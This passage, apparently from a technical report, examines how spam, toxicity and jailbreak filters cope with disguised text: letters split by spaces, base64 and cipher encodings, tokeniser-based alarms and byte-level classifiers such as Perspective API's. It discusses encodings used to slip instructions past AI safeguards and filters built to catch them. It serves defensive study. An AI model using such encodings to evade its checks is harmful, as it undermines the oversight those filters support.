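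The paper's explanation is a "hard bottleneck" caused by the fixed vocabulary. That seems too strong, because Llama 3.1 reached 61.3% with essentially the same vocabulary, although it is a larger model and the two tests may differ in detail. A more cautious reading is that a subword model needs much more data to learn the same thing. That is still a good reason to use a byte-level model when training a small classifier on a modest set of labelled messages.

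### Patches and word-based encoders

Models that group bytes may lose some of this advantage. If a model starts a new patch at every space, "p r i z e" becomes five one-letter patches, and the model's large network receives much the same fragments as a subword model would.

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) tests byte-level models of this kind, all trained on clean text. Two scored 54.0% on HellaSwag in capitals, but 31.0% and 30.8% when spaces were added between the letters. A third fell from 60.7% to 31.2%. The third model was better without the spaces but scored about the same as the others with them, which suggests that the grouping causes the drop. However, the plain ByT5 model in TokSuite also scored close to chance.

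A byte-level model that groups bytes can still outperform a subword model. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found that two byte-level models with learned groups clearly outperformed a subword Llama 3.2 on text with five kinds of noise, including added spacing. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a hierarchical byte model gained most over a plain Transformer on text with random capitals, missing letters or repeated letters, but only came close to the best competitor on spaced-out text. However, the average scores in that comparison ranged from 27.7% to 29.0%, too close to the 25% expected from guessing for us to conclude much.

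No test isolates what happens inside BLT, but its design suggests two difficulties. The letter after each space is hard to predict, so many letters will probably start a patch of their own. BLT's extra vectors also each cover at most eight bytes, so none covers all nine bytes of "p r i z e". Bolmo has a similar problem, because the longest old token that ends at the final "e" is just that letter, perhaps with the space before it.

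Splitting a word should most affect encoders that compute one vector per word. Byte2Word would treat "p r i z e" as five words, and RETVec, a Google encoder that also works word by word, probably would too. Their later layers could still combine the five vectors, but the part that handles misspellings well never receives the whole word.

### Joining the letters first

A filter can often avoid the problem by repairing the text before passing it to a model. One simple rule joins any run of three or more single letters that have the same separator between them. "P r i z e" and "p-r-i-z-e" both become "prize", so a subword or byte-level model receives the word in its usual form. The rule also turns "U S A" into "USA", which is harmless, but it doesn't repair "pri ze" because the pieces are longer than single letters.

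A word-list filter can allow a space or punctuation mark between any two letters of an entry. This finds "pri ze" but causes new false alarms. With "cop" on the list, the filter would flag "disco party", because the letters c, o and p follow one another across the space. Requiring each match to start and end at the edge of a word prevents this, but the filter then misses words when the spaces around them have been moved.

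The filter should make these repairs in a copy and also check the original, as it should with look-alike characters. The number of false alarms would depend on the messages, so an operator would have to test the repairs on real mail.

### Fragmentation as an alarm

A filter can also treat the fragments themselves as a warning. The usual measure is

characters per token = number of characters in the text ÷ number of tokens.

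If "prize" is one token, it averages 5 characters per token. "P r i z e" has nine characters, and a tokeniser that attaches each space to the next letter splits it into five tokens, so the average falls to 1.8. With hyphens instead of spaces, each character becomes its own token and the average is 1.

In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) of the software company JFrog describe a filter they built on this measure. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character passage from a Martin Luther King speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

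They collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each in five ways: base64, binary digits, the Caesar cipher, reversed text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. For each of four tokenisers, they then looked for the threshold that best separated the disguised texts from the originals.

| Tokeniser | Threshold | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
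| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

The paper does not give separate rates for detection and false alarms, but its figures allow an estimate. For each tokeniser, accuracy was the same on base64, binary, Caesar and leetspeak texts, probably because the filter caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, it flagged about 0.4% of ordinary prompts with Llama 3.2's tokeniser, 0.8% with GPT-4o's and Qwen 3's, and 1.2% with Gemma 3's. It would also have missed 0.2% to 0.6% of the reversed texts.

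These are good results, but false alarms can outnumber real ones when disguised messages are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 messages are disguised and the filter catches them all. With a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, it also flags about 800 innocent messages, so about eight out of nine alarms are false. An operator would do better to send flagged messages for a closer check than to block them.

Zychlinski and Kainan apparently chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. They fitted a single number to about 120,000 texts, so this reuse probably matters less than the narrow choice of prompts. Roughly 60% of the prompts came from two datasets, one about a science display and one about the computer game Dota 2.

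Zychlinski and Kainan did not test split words. The filter should still flag a message with a space after every letter, since it has at most about two characters per token. But splitting only the word "prize" in a message of 400 characters and 100 tokens lowers the average from 4.0 to about 3.9 characters per token. For mixed messages, they therefore propose computing the average over a sliding window of a few tokens. They illustrate this with a window of five tokens but report no error rates.

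### Ordinary text that looks fragmented

Short windows will probably cause many more false alarms, because ordinary text is full of short tokens. Qwen 3's tokeniser makes every digit a separate token, so a phone number averages 1 character per token. A typo can also cause a false alarm. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits "doctro" into three tokens, which gives 2.0 characters per token, well below its threshold of 2.71. GPT-4o's splits it into two, which gives 3.0, just above its threshold of 2.92.

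Other languages are a bigger problem. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, GPT-2's tokeniser uses an average of 1.30 tokens per English word and 4.91 per Persian word. The gap is smaller in newer tokenisers. GPT-4o's uses 1.24 for English and 1.93 for Persian, and Qwen 3's uses 1.28 and 2.45.

The next table gives rough values for characters per token, calculated from such figures. Word lengths come from ByT5's byte counts, assuming two bytes per Persian letter, with one space added per word. The Turkish values are upper limits because some Turkish letters also take two bytes.

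| Tokeniser | Threshold | English | Turkish | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-2 | none set | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

A filter with these thresholds would flag the average Persian message as disguised. The average Turkish message would pass, but so narrowly that the filter would still flag many Turkish messages.

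Zychlinski and Kainan ran into the same problem with Chinese and Arabic. Their solution is to run GPT-2's tokeniser as well, decode each of its tokens separately and compute

ratio = total length of the decoded tokens ÷ length of the text.

The ratio of decoded characters to original characters is 1 for English when each token is decoded separately. GPT-2's tokeniser often splits a Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, usually a replacement mark. The three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you") become six tokens, so the ratio is at least 2. The filter therefore classifies text with a ratio above 1 as non-Latin and does not flag it as disguised English.

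This removes the false alarms, but it also leaves those languages without a working way to detect disguised text. Zychlinski and Kainan did not study disguised text in non-Latin scripts because they had no concrete evidence that it succeeds in practice. The ratio is also unlikely to help with Turkish, since GPT-2's tokeniser has whole tokens for letters such as "ü" and "ı". Identifying the language first and setting a threshold for each one would be fairer, although short or mixed-language messages would still be difficult.

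### What a byte-level filter could measure instead

A byte-level model offers no such signal. Each unit is one byte, so "prize" and "p r i z e" both come to exactly one byte per unit. It would have to use something else, such as how surprising each byte is given the ones before it:

surprise(xᵢ) = −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The entropy that BLT uses to place its patches is the average surprise over all possible next bytes, weighted by the model's probability for each. Surprise depends on which byte appears. If a model gives "e" a probability of 0.9 after "priz" and a space a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "p", the "e" has a surprise of only 0.15 bits and the space about 10 bits. In a fully split message, the model would soon assign the spaces a high probability, so the surprise would be greatest near the beginning.

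It is unclear how well a byte-level model's surprise would identify disguised text. Zychlinski and Kainan tested the subword equivalent, perplexity, with three small language models. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate disguised prompts from ordinary ones, but perplexity combined with characters per token did. Ordinary text can also be surprising if it contains names, rare words or typos. Computing surprise also requires running a language model over the whole message, whereas a system that already tokenises its input can calculate characters per token with almost no extra computation.

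A filter for a model with patches could use the average number of bytes per patch. If the patches are cut at spaces, "p r i z e" has nine bytes in five patches, or 1.8 bytes per patch, the same value as before. Such a filter would probably have the same trouble with other languages, and nobody seems to have tested one.

### Hardened tokenisers

Developers can also change the tokeniser of a subword classifier so that splitting a word affects the classifier less. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two small classifiers for detecting attempts to override an AI system's instructions. Both have a modified tokeniser intended to resist fragmented tokens and inserted whitespace. The card does not explain the modification.

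Meta reports a large improvement over the first version. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless English prompts, the old classifier caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one with 86 million parameters caught 97.5%. But Meta attributes this to a new training objective, which penalises overconfident errors on harmless prompts, and does not measure the tokeniser's effect separately. The figures therefore don't show whether the hardened tokeniser works.

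Splitting also uses up more of a classifier's input window. Both of Meta's models process at most 512 tokens at a time. At one token per letter, that is about 116 English words, so an ordinary message might no longer fit. Meta recommends dividing longer inputs into segments and checking them all. A filter that truncated the input instead would leave the rest of the message unchecked.

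## Can a filter recognise base64 and other whole-text encodings?

A filter can handle base64 quite reliably if it decodes the text with software and then checks the result. A filter that reads bytes still needs this step, because base64 consists of ordinary ASCII characters that stand for other bytes. Large language models can often decode base64 unaided, but they make more mistakes when the string is long or has been encoded several times.

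### How base64 rewrites "prize"

Base64 leaves none of a word's spelling in place, unlike typos, look-alikes and inserted spaces, which leave part of it. Anyone can still decode it without a key. People mostly use it to send images and other files through systems built for text, such as email.

The encoder takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. Six bits can hold the values 0 to 63. Capital letters stand for 0 to 25, lowercase letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, "+" for 62 and "/" for 63. GNU's *basenc*, a common conversion program, offers a version for web addresses and file names that uses "-" and "_" instead of "+" and "/".

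| Bytes | Groups of six bits | Values | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 72 69 ("pri") | 011100 000111 001001 101001 | 28, 7, 9, 41 | cHJp |
| 7A 65 ("ze") | 011110 100110 010100 | 30, 38, 20 | emU= |

The second row has only 16 bits, so the encoder adds two zeros to complete the third group and writes an equals sign in place of the fourth. *RFC 4648 Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), the internet standard for base64 and related encodings, requires this padding unless another specification allows it to be omitted.

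A decoder reverses the steps. For a full block with character values v₁ to v₄ and bytes b₁ to b₃,

v₁ × 64³ + v₂ × 64² + v₃ × 64 + v₄ = b₁ × 256² + b₂ × 256 + b₃.

Both sides are the same 24-bit number. For "cHJp" and "pri" it is 7,369,321.

### One word, three forms

Since each block covers three bytes, the encoded form of a word depends on where the word starts.

| Text | Base64 |
|---|---|
| prize | cHJpemU= |
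| one space, then prize | IHByaXpl |
| two spaces, then prize | ICBwcml6ZQ== |
| three spaces, then prize | ICAgcHJpemU= |

Three spaces fill a block of their own, so "cHJpemU=" reappears after them. The same three forms occur after any text, although the characters at either end can change because they share bits with the neighbouring letters. In each form, six characters depend only on "prize": "cHJpem", "ByaXpl" and "wcml6Z".

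A word list could therefore look for those three strings without decoding anything. But it would need three more for "Prize", whose first form begins "UHJpem", and a line break in the middle of a string would prevent a match. Decoding first is simpler because the filter then only has to look for the word itself.

Other reversible encodings follow similar rules.

| Encoding | "prize" | Forms by position | Most bits per character |
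|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (base16) | 7072697A65 | 1 | 4 |
| Base32 | OBZGS6TF | 5 | 5 |
| Base64 | cHJpemU= | 3 | 6 |
| Caesar cipher, three places | sulch | 1 | 4.7 |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | kirav | 1 | 4.7 |

Hexadecimal encodes each byte separately, so the word looks the same wherever it appears. Both letter ciphers replace each letter with another and keep the word's length and pattern.

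### Are bytes easier to learn from than subwords?

A byte-level model receives "cHJpemU=", the base64 encoding of "prize", as the hexadecimal bytes 63 48 4A 70 65 6D 55 3D. The bytes 70 and 65 also occur in "prize", where they stand for "p" and "e", but in base64 they stand for the decimal values 41 and 30. The model can interpret them only if it has learned base64 in training.

A byte-level model might learn base64 more easily than a subword model would. Each original byte depends on just two neighbouring characters in a block of four. The first byte takes all six bits of the first character and the top two bits of the second, giving 256 combinations. A model that keeps track of its position in the block only has to learn a small, fixed table. A subword tokeniser cuts the string into pieces of uneven length that can straddle two blocks. It might split "cHJpemU=" into "cHJ" and "pemU=" in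 one message, and into "cH", "Jp" and "emU=" in another where different text comes before it.

However, a subword model can memorise what the tokens in very common base64 strings mean, such as the encoded openings of standard data formats, without learning the arithmetic. A model with patches may also lose much of its speed on base64, because base64 characters are hard to predict and many of them would start a new patch under a fixed entropy threshold.

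None of the tests described below included a model known to read bytes, so the supposed advantage of reading bytes is a guess. The nearest evidence is in *Byte Language Models*, where a byte-level model was much better at manipulating letters than its subword counterpart.

### How well current models decode

Even small commercial models now handle short base64 strings easily. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on texts containing plainly encoded messages.

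| Model | Base64 (87 texts) | Hexadecimal (56 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 55 |

The models didn't have to identify the code, and the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation. A filter's task is harder because it must first detect the encoded string.

Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*. They collected 634 malicious scripts and asked models to list the web addresses, file names and similar details in them. Some of these details were readable as written, and others had been disguised by one or more reversible operations. The table gives the percentage of details found by each of four models, of the ten tested. "One decoding" means a single step such as base64, while the last two columns also count operations such as joining pieces of text.

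| Model | In plain sight | One decoding | Two operations | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 91.7 | 82.4 | 69.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 88.2 | 63.5 | 54.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.9 | 16.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

Part of the loss comes from models overlooking details in long scripts, since even GPT-5.6 Terra missed 8% of those in plain sight. The models were also generally worse in longer scripts at finding details that simple pattern matching misses. The last column covers only 21 cases, so 19.0% and 23.8% are four and five successes. Still, every model that could decode at all did much worse with three or more operations than with one decoding.

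*Base64Bench*, a test from October 2025, measured how the length of a string affects models' accuracy with base64. It used 1,700 strings, from common words to long random keys, and the models had to encode or decode each one without tools or written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 75.9% of answers exactly right, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 73.7% and GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting with 65.8%. Most of the models were better at decoding than at encoding. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, could handle some common words but very little else.

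Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters. If errors are independent, that corresponds to about 99.6% accuracy per character (0.996¹³⁰ ≈ 0.59). At that rate, it would decode only about 3% of 800-character strings without error, which fits the finding that it was the only model to decode any strings of that length, and decoded very few.

Most filters don't need perfect decoding. When answers 95% similar to the right one counted as correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6%. Although one wrong character makes a password useless, a judge can still recognise a fraudulent lottery message that says "prive" instead of "prize".

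A model may also refuse the task. *Base64Bench* left out three newer Claude models because they refused or set off safety filters too often, and Kim and colleagues left out two others because they refused to process the scripts. An operator who uses such a model as a judge has to decide how to treat a message when the model refuses.

The available results for letter ciphers are older. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, tested mostly models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 98% of texts exactly from a Caesar cipher with a shift of three, 92% from Atbash and 96% from Morse code. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 66%, 12% and 81%. Neither model recovered any texts from Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as five As and Bs. Maskey and colleagues conclude that the models could read only codes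 that were common in their training data. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post from 2024, gives a similar explanation for why models can read base64, which appears on many web pages.

Models of that period could also describe how to decode a cipher and still decode it incorrectly. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o correctly explained how to undo a shift of three places, then turned "udnler coptzh" into "ranker zlmqwe". Moving each letter back three places gives an answer that starts with "raki".

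Small filter models are much weaker at handling encoded text than the large models above. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that two open filter models flagged almost no text in byte or letter codes, and that the general models these filters were built from could not decode most of the encodings tested.

### Entropy as a first check

A filter can look for encoded text by measuring how evenly a string uses its characters. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which BLT computes from predicted bytes and a filter can compute from character counts:

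H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the string made up of the character c. If all 64 base64 characters are equally common, the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits per character. This is the ceiling, apart from the small effect of the padding. Long English text has a little over 4 bits per character, so a long base64 string stands out.

Short strings do not, because a string of n characters can have at most log₂ n bits per character.

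| String | Length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| prize | 5 | 2.32 |
| computer | 8 | 3.00 |
| cHJpemU= | 8 | 3.00 |
| You have won a prize | 20 | 3.62 |
| WW91IGhhdmUgd29uIGEgcHJpemU= | 28 | 4.16 |

The last row is the base64 form of the sentence above it. "Computer" and "cHJpemU=" have the same entropy because each consists of eight different characters.

*SecretSifter* (2026), a tool that searches web traffic for exposed passwords and keys, uses a default threshold of 3.5 bits. A string needs at least twelve different characters to reach that value, so the encoded word "prize" can't reach it. The plain sentence in the table does, so a threshold this low makes sense only for strings without spaces.

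In short samples, even base64-encoded random data has a measured entropy well below 6 bits per character. By calculation, a random base64 string averages about 4.0 bits per character at 20 characters and 5.5 at 100. *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) found that reliably distinguishing base64-encoded random data from plain text took at least 100 bytes. Base64 made from ordinary prose is probably even harder to distinguish, because its characters are less evenly distributed.

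Entropy fails to detect some encodings however long the text is. *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages* (2022) warns that it can miss encodings with small alphabets. Hexadecimal, for example, can never exceed 4 bits per character. A Caesar cipher leaves the entropy of the letters unchanged, since it only changes which letter has which frequency.

### Decoding the text and scanning it again

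For base64, attempting to decode a string is a better test than measuring its entropy. A mail filter could proceed as follows.

1. Find candidates, such as runs of at least 16 characters from either version of the base64 alphabet.
2. Decode each candidate in a copy and keep the original.
3. Check that the result is readable text, a known file type or another encoded string.
4. Scan the decoded text in the same way as the rest of the message.
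5. Repeat the steps on the result, up to a fixed number of rounds.

Real base64 often contains spaces and line breaks, which makes candidates harder to find. The test data in *Fast Forgiving Base64 Decoding with SIMD Instructions* (2026) include email files split into lines of 76 characters and internet address records of 350 characters split by spaces into seven sections. A filter has to join such sections before decoding. It can't delete every space in a message, because English words also consist of base64 characters and a whole paragraph would become one long candidate. Joining only long sections of equal length, plus a shorter last one, would mostly avoid this problem.

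The readability check removes most accidental candidates. The word "computer" is formally valid base64, but it decodes to bytes that start with 72 89 in hexadecimal, which is not valid UTF-8. If the decoded bytes were random, the chance that n of them were all printable ASCII characters would be (95 ÷ 256)ⁿ. That is 5% for a four-character string, which decodes to three bytes, and about 7 in a million for a sixteen-character string. So the check is weak on short strings, for much the same reason as entropy. A filter can still decode short strings and look only for entries on its word list, because the five bytes of "prize" will hardly ever appear by chance.

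The check should accept valid UTF-8 in any language, because an ASCII-only check would reject an encoded message in Persian. The decoded bytes may also be UTF-16.

The fifth step deals with text encoded more than once. Encoding "cHJpemU=" again gives "Y0hKcGVtVT0=", and one round of decoding only leads back to "cHJpemU=". The filter needs a limit on the number of rounds, because trying five decoders at each round could produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 versions of a single string after three rounds. It also needs a limit on total size if it unpacks compressed files, which can expand enormously.

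Data from Kim and colleagues give some idea of how many rounds are worthwhile. A fixed set of common operations could recover 492 of the hidden details in the malicious scripts they studied. Of these, 315 needed one operation, 156 needed two and 21 needed more, so two rounds would have covered 96%. However, messages to a chatbot or mail server may well differ from malicious scripts, and the operations include joining text as well as decoding it.

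Shavit (2026), in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection*, describes a filter that uses part of this procedure to protect AI agents from text written to make them break their rules. The filter looks for base64-like strings, decodes them once, and passes the original and decoded text to a language model in overlapping segments. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it caught 98% of attacks, compared with about 60% when GPT-5.2 judged the whole input by itself. The two setups differ in several ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from decoding. The filter also took up to three times as long.

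It matters whether the model or the filter runs the decoder. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a set of text tools, including one for base64, and let the model decide when to call them. With the tools, it found 73% of the details in plain sight, up from 67%, but fewer of those that needed a fixed operation, partly because the tool calls led to more unusable answers. A filter that decodes every candidate automatically doesn't need those tool calls and so avoids this problem.

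### Keys, images and attachments

Most base64 that reaches a filter is harmless. Email programs use it for attachments, web pages use it for small images, and programmers paste base64 keys and identifiers into messages when they ask for help. A mail filter that blocked all base64 would block nearly every message with an attachment.

Entropy checks have long caused false alarms in scanners for leaked passwords. According to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), base64-encoded resources and file names with random-looking codes set off many of them in web code. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that such tools calculate entropy correctly but mistake dummy strings for real secrets.

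*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested one scanner on 292,527 lines of code from four projects and found that all ten of its alarms were false. One came from a list of the characters allowed in web addresses. Such a list contains each character once, so it has the highest possible entropy for its length.

*SecretSifter* reduces false alarms by using rules for known harmless strings and, for many kinds of key, requiring a revealing name nearby, such as the name of a service. A content filter can use context similarly. For example, email headers normally state which parts are in base64 and what kind of file each part contains.

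Decoding settles many of the remaining cases. A PNG image always starts with the same eight bytes, so its base64 form starts with "iVBORw0K", and the filter can send it to an image scanner. Keys and encrypted messages both decode to bytes that look random and fail the readability check, so the filter cannot tell them apart. The operator has to choose whether to let such strings through, hold them for review or remove them, and a company's mail server may need a different rule from a public chatbot.

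### Codes that the filter does not know

The procedure works only for encodings on the filter's list. A Caesar cipher is easy to add, because the filter has only 25 shifts to try and usually just one gives readable text. A general substitution cipher, in which any letter can stand for any other, has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), too many to try one by one.

A program can still solve such a cipher from letter frequencies and common words if the text is long enough. The minimum length is approximately

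log₂(number of keys) ÷ redundancy per letter = 88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters,

where redundancy is the difference between the 4.7 bits that a letter could carry and the roughly 1.5 bits that it carries in English. Below this length, several keys give plausible text and nothing in the message shows which is right. *ALICE* (2025), a neural network trained to solve these ciphers, often made five or more errors on texts of under 30 characters. By about 75 characters, over 90% of its solutions had at most one error, and from about 150 characters some 95% had none.

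Many disguises are not standard codes. In the scripts that Kim and colleagues studied, 1,722 details were hidden, and the fixed set of operations recovered only 29% of them. The rest depended on instructions particular to each script, such as a loop that builds a web address piece by piece. GPT-5.6 Terra found 35% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 46%, so a language model can recover some details that standard decoders miss.

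A filter can also flag text as encoded without decoding it, for instance because it has few characters per token. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020) trained a classifier of this kind on disguised strings in phone apps, but found that it mostly missed strings of digits, because ordinary text contains those too.

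## What have character-level and byte-level filters achieved in service?

Google has deployed at least two filters that read bytes or characters instead of subword tokens. In December 2021 its Jigsaw unit launched a byte-level classifier for abusive comments, and by November 2023 Gmail's spam filter was using a character-level encoder called RETVec. The published results are good, especially for languages other than English and for computing cost. But the tests on disguised text took place outside the live services, and part of the benefit came from training on altered text, which also helps subword models.

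### How Charformer groups bytes

Jigsaw's Perspective API scores the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one so disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API's byte-level classifier uses a design that Tay, Tran and colleagues (2021) developed in *Charformer* to make byte-level Transformers faster.

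BLT cuts the text into patches at definite boundaries. Charformer instead tries blocks of one, two, three and four bytes at every position and mixes them. The candidate blocks for "prizes" are as follows.

| Block length | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, r, i, z, e, s |
| 2 | pr, iz, es |
| 3 | pri, zes |
| 4 | priz, es (with padding) |

Each byte belongs to one block of each length. The "z" belongs to "z", "iz", "zes" and "priz". Charformer processes it in four steps.

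1. It computes a vector vₖ for the block of length k by averaging the vectors of the bytes in that block.
2. It gives each block a score, sₖ = w · vₖ, where w is a vector that the model learned in training.
3. It turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: Pₖ = exp(sₖ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).
4. It replaces the vector at "z" with the weighted sum P₁v₁ + P₂v₂ + P₃v₃ + P₄v₄.

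If the scores were 0, 1, 2 and 1, the weights would be 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20, so "zes" would contribute about half of the new vector. Finally, Charformer shortens the sequence by averaging neighbouring vectors. Jigsaw's version averages them in pairs, so the six bytes of "prizes" reach the Transformer as three vectors.

Averaging loses the order of the letters, so "pri" and "irp" have the same average. The blocks also start at fixed places, so "ri" is never a block of two in "prizes". Charformer therefore begins with a convolution, a small learned operation that mixes each byte's vector with those of its neighbours. Tay and colleagues also tried adding the blocks that start at other places, but this took more computation and gave no better results.

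As with fixed-length patches, one extra byte earlier in a message can change how a word is split. The convolution should reduce this effect, and the model has to learn from examples to handle the variation that remains.

Tay and colleagues tested Charformer on two public collections of online comments. A subword model classified 81.2% and 91.5% of the comments correctly, a plain byte-level model 82.8% and 93.2%, and a Charformer of the same size 83.0% and 92.7%. The gain over the subword model seems to come from reading bytes, although the subword figures are from an earlier paper and the conditions may have differed. Charformer added speed, completing 11 to 15 training steps per second, depending on how far it shortened the sequence, compared with 8.2 for the plain byte-level model.

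### The Perspective API classifier

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw turned this design into a filter. Jigsaw built two models, with 102 million and 268 million parameters. The first training stage was split evenly between general web text and a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. The models then learned to predict toxicity from 38 million labelled comments in 18 languages, mostly English.

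A filter does not need to generate text, so the team removed the decoder after the first training stage and added a small output layer for the score. This sped up the second stage from 26.5 to 32.9 steps per second. A plain byte-level model ran at 18.3 steps per second.

Lees and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC-ROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The comments came from real traffic to the service, and some were translated.

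| Model | Input | Parameters (millions) | English | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom mBERT | subwords | 235 | 0.982 | 0.840 |
| mT5-small | subwords | 148 | 0.969 | 0.878 |
| mT5-base | subwords | 278 | 0.973 | 0.906 |
| Jigsaw, smaller | bytes | 102 | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| Jigsaw, larger | bytes | 268 | 0.977 | 0.919 |

The custom mBERT, a subword model, did best in English. Jigsaw had trained it on the private comment collection, with a vocabulary of 200,000 pieces built from those comments. It did much worse in some other languages, scoring 0.649 in Japanese, where the smaller byte-level model scored 0.867.

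The smaller byte-level model's lead over mT5-base comes entirely from Korean. Without Korean, mT5-base would be very slightly ahead, though it has nearly three times as many parameters. The larger byte-level model is about the size of mT5-base and beat it in eleven of the twelve languages. Some of that advantage probably comes from training data, because both of Jigsaw's byte-level models had trained on billions of comments in the first stage, while mT5 had trained only on general web text.

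### A test with readable substitutes

Lees and colleagues also tested the smaller model on disguised English comments. For each letter, they listed substitutes that a person could still read, such as "4" for "a". A vowel could also be replaced with an asterisk or deleted. They then replaced each letter with a given probability, from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points, and chose the substitute at random. At 30%, a five-letter word such as "prize" has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of staying unchanged.

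The byte-level model, mT5-small, the custom mBERT and Jigsaw's previous classifier performed about equally well on unaltered comments. All four got worse as the rate of alteration increased, but the byte-level model did best at every rate above zero. None of them was specially trained for this test.

The lead over mBERT is the stronger evidence for byte-level input, because both models were trained on the same collection of comments. The models also differ in design and training method, however, so the test does not isolate the effect of byte-level input.

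The team then trained two of the models further on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model recovered fully, reaching an AUC-ROC of 86.0 out of 100. mT5-small reached 84.5, which was 2.1 points below its score on clean comments. The byte-level model still led, but by only 1.5 points.

This test used random substitutes, so it measured average rather than worst-case robustness. Lees and colleagues say they wanted a controlled comparison and did not try to imitate how people really disguise comments.

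The byte-level model also adapted well to abuse expressed through emoji. After further training on examples, the smaller version classified 90.0% of a set of English test sentences correctly, compared with 86.0% for mT5-small and 87.9% for an English-only model built for the task. Lees and colleagues suggest that the learned grouping of bytes may have adapted to emoji during training, whereas a subword model has a fixed vocabulary.

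### From launch to closure

In December 2021 Jigsaw used the larger model to add ten languages to the Perspective API: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hindi in Latin letters, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. Lees and colleagues report that earlier candidate models for these languages had been inaccurate, biased or too slow. The larger model was the first to meet Jigsaw's standards, and the launch caused no operational problems.

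The ten launch languages did not include English. Jigsaw kept its older English classifier in place and offered the new model only as an experimental option for English. The disguise test therefore covered a different model size and language from those in the launch. It supports the design but does not measure how much disguised text the live service caught.

The model took about 200 milliseconds to score a typical comment, at about 15 comments per second. In a separate load test, the smaller model took 45 milliseconds while handling 1,000 comments per second on a single TPU, a chip that Google makes for neural networks. The smaller model could be faster even under the heavier load because it does less work per comment, and because a server that processes comments in groups waits less time for each group to fill when traffic is heavy.

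Using one model for all languages also simplified maintenance, because Jigsaw no longer had to match each model with the right vocabulary file or guess a comment's language before choosing a model. The larger model also did better than mT5-base on comments that mix languages, with an AUC-ROC of 0.902 compared with 0.873 on a set taken from real traffic.

Reading bytes did not prevent the model from learning unwanted associations. It ranked harmless sentences containing a Korean or a Japanese word for "homosexual" at least as high for toxicity as toxic sentences without the word. A later paper, *Toxic Bias*, found that the API's multilingual model gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, even when the researchers compared translations of the same text. This finding does not show that byte input caused the difference.

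The service will run only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to another one, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission has changed. It does not mention any problem with the classifier. Many social scientists have used the API to measure toxicity, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) consider the lessons of its closure for research in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

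### RETVec: one vector for each word

Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed RETVec at Google for filters that face deliberate misspellings. It reads characters rather than bytes and computes one vector for each word, which it passes to an ordinary classifier.

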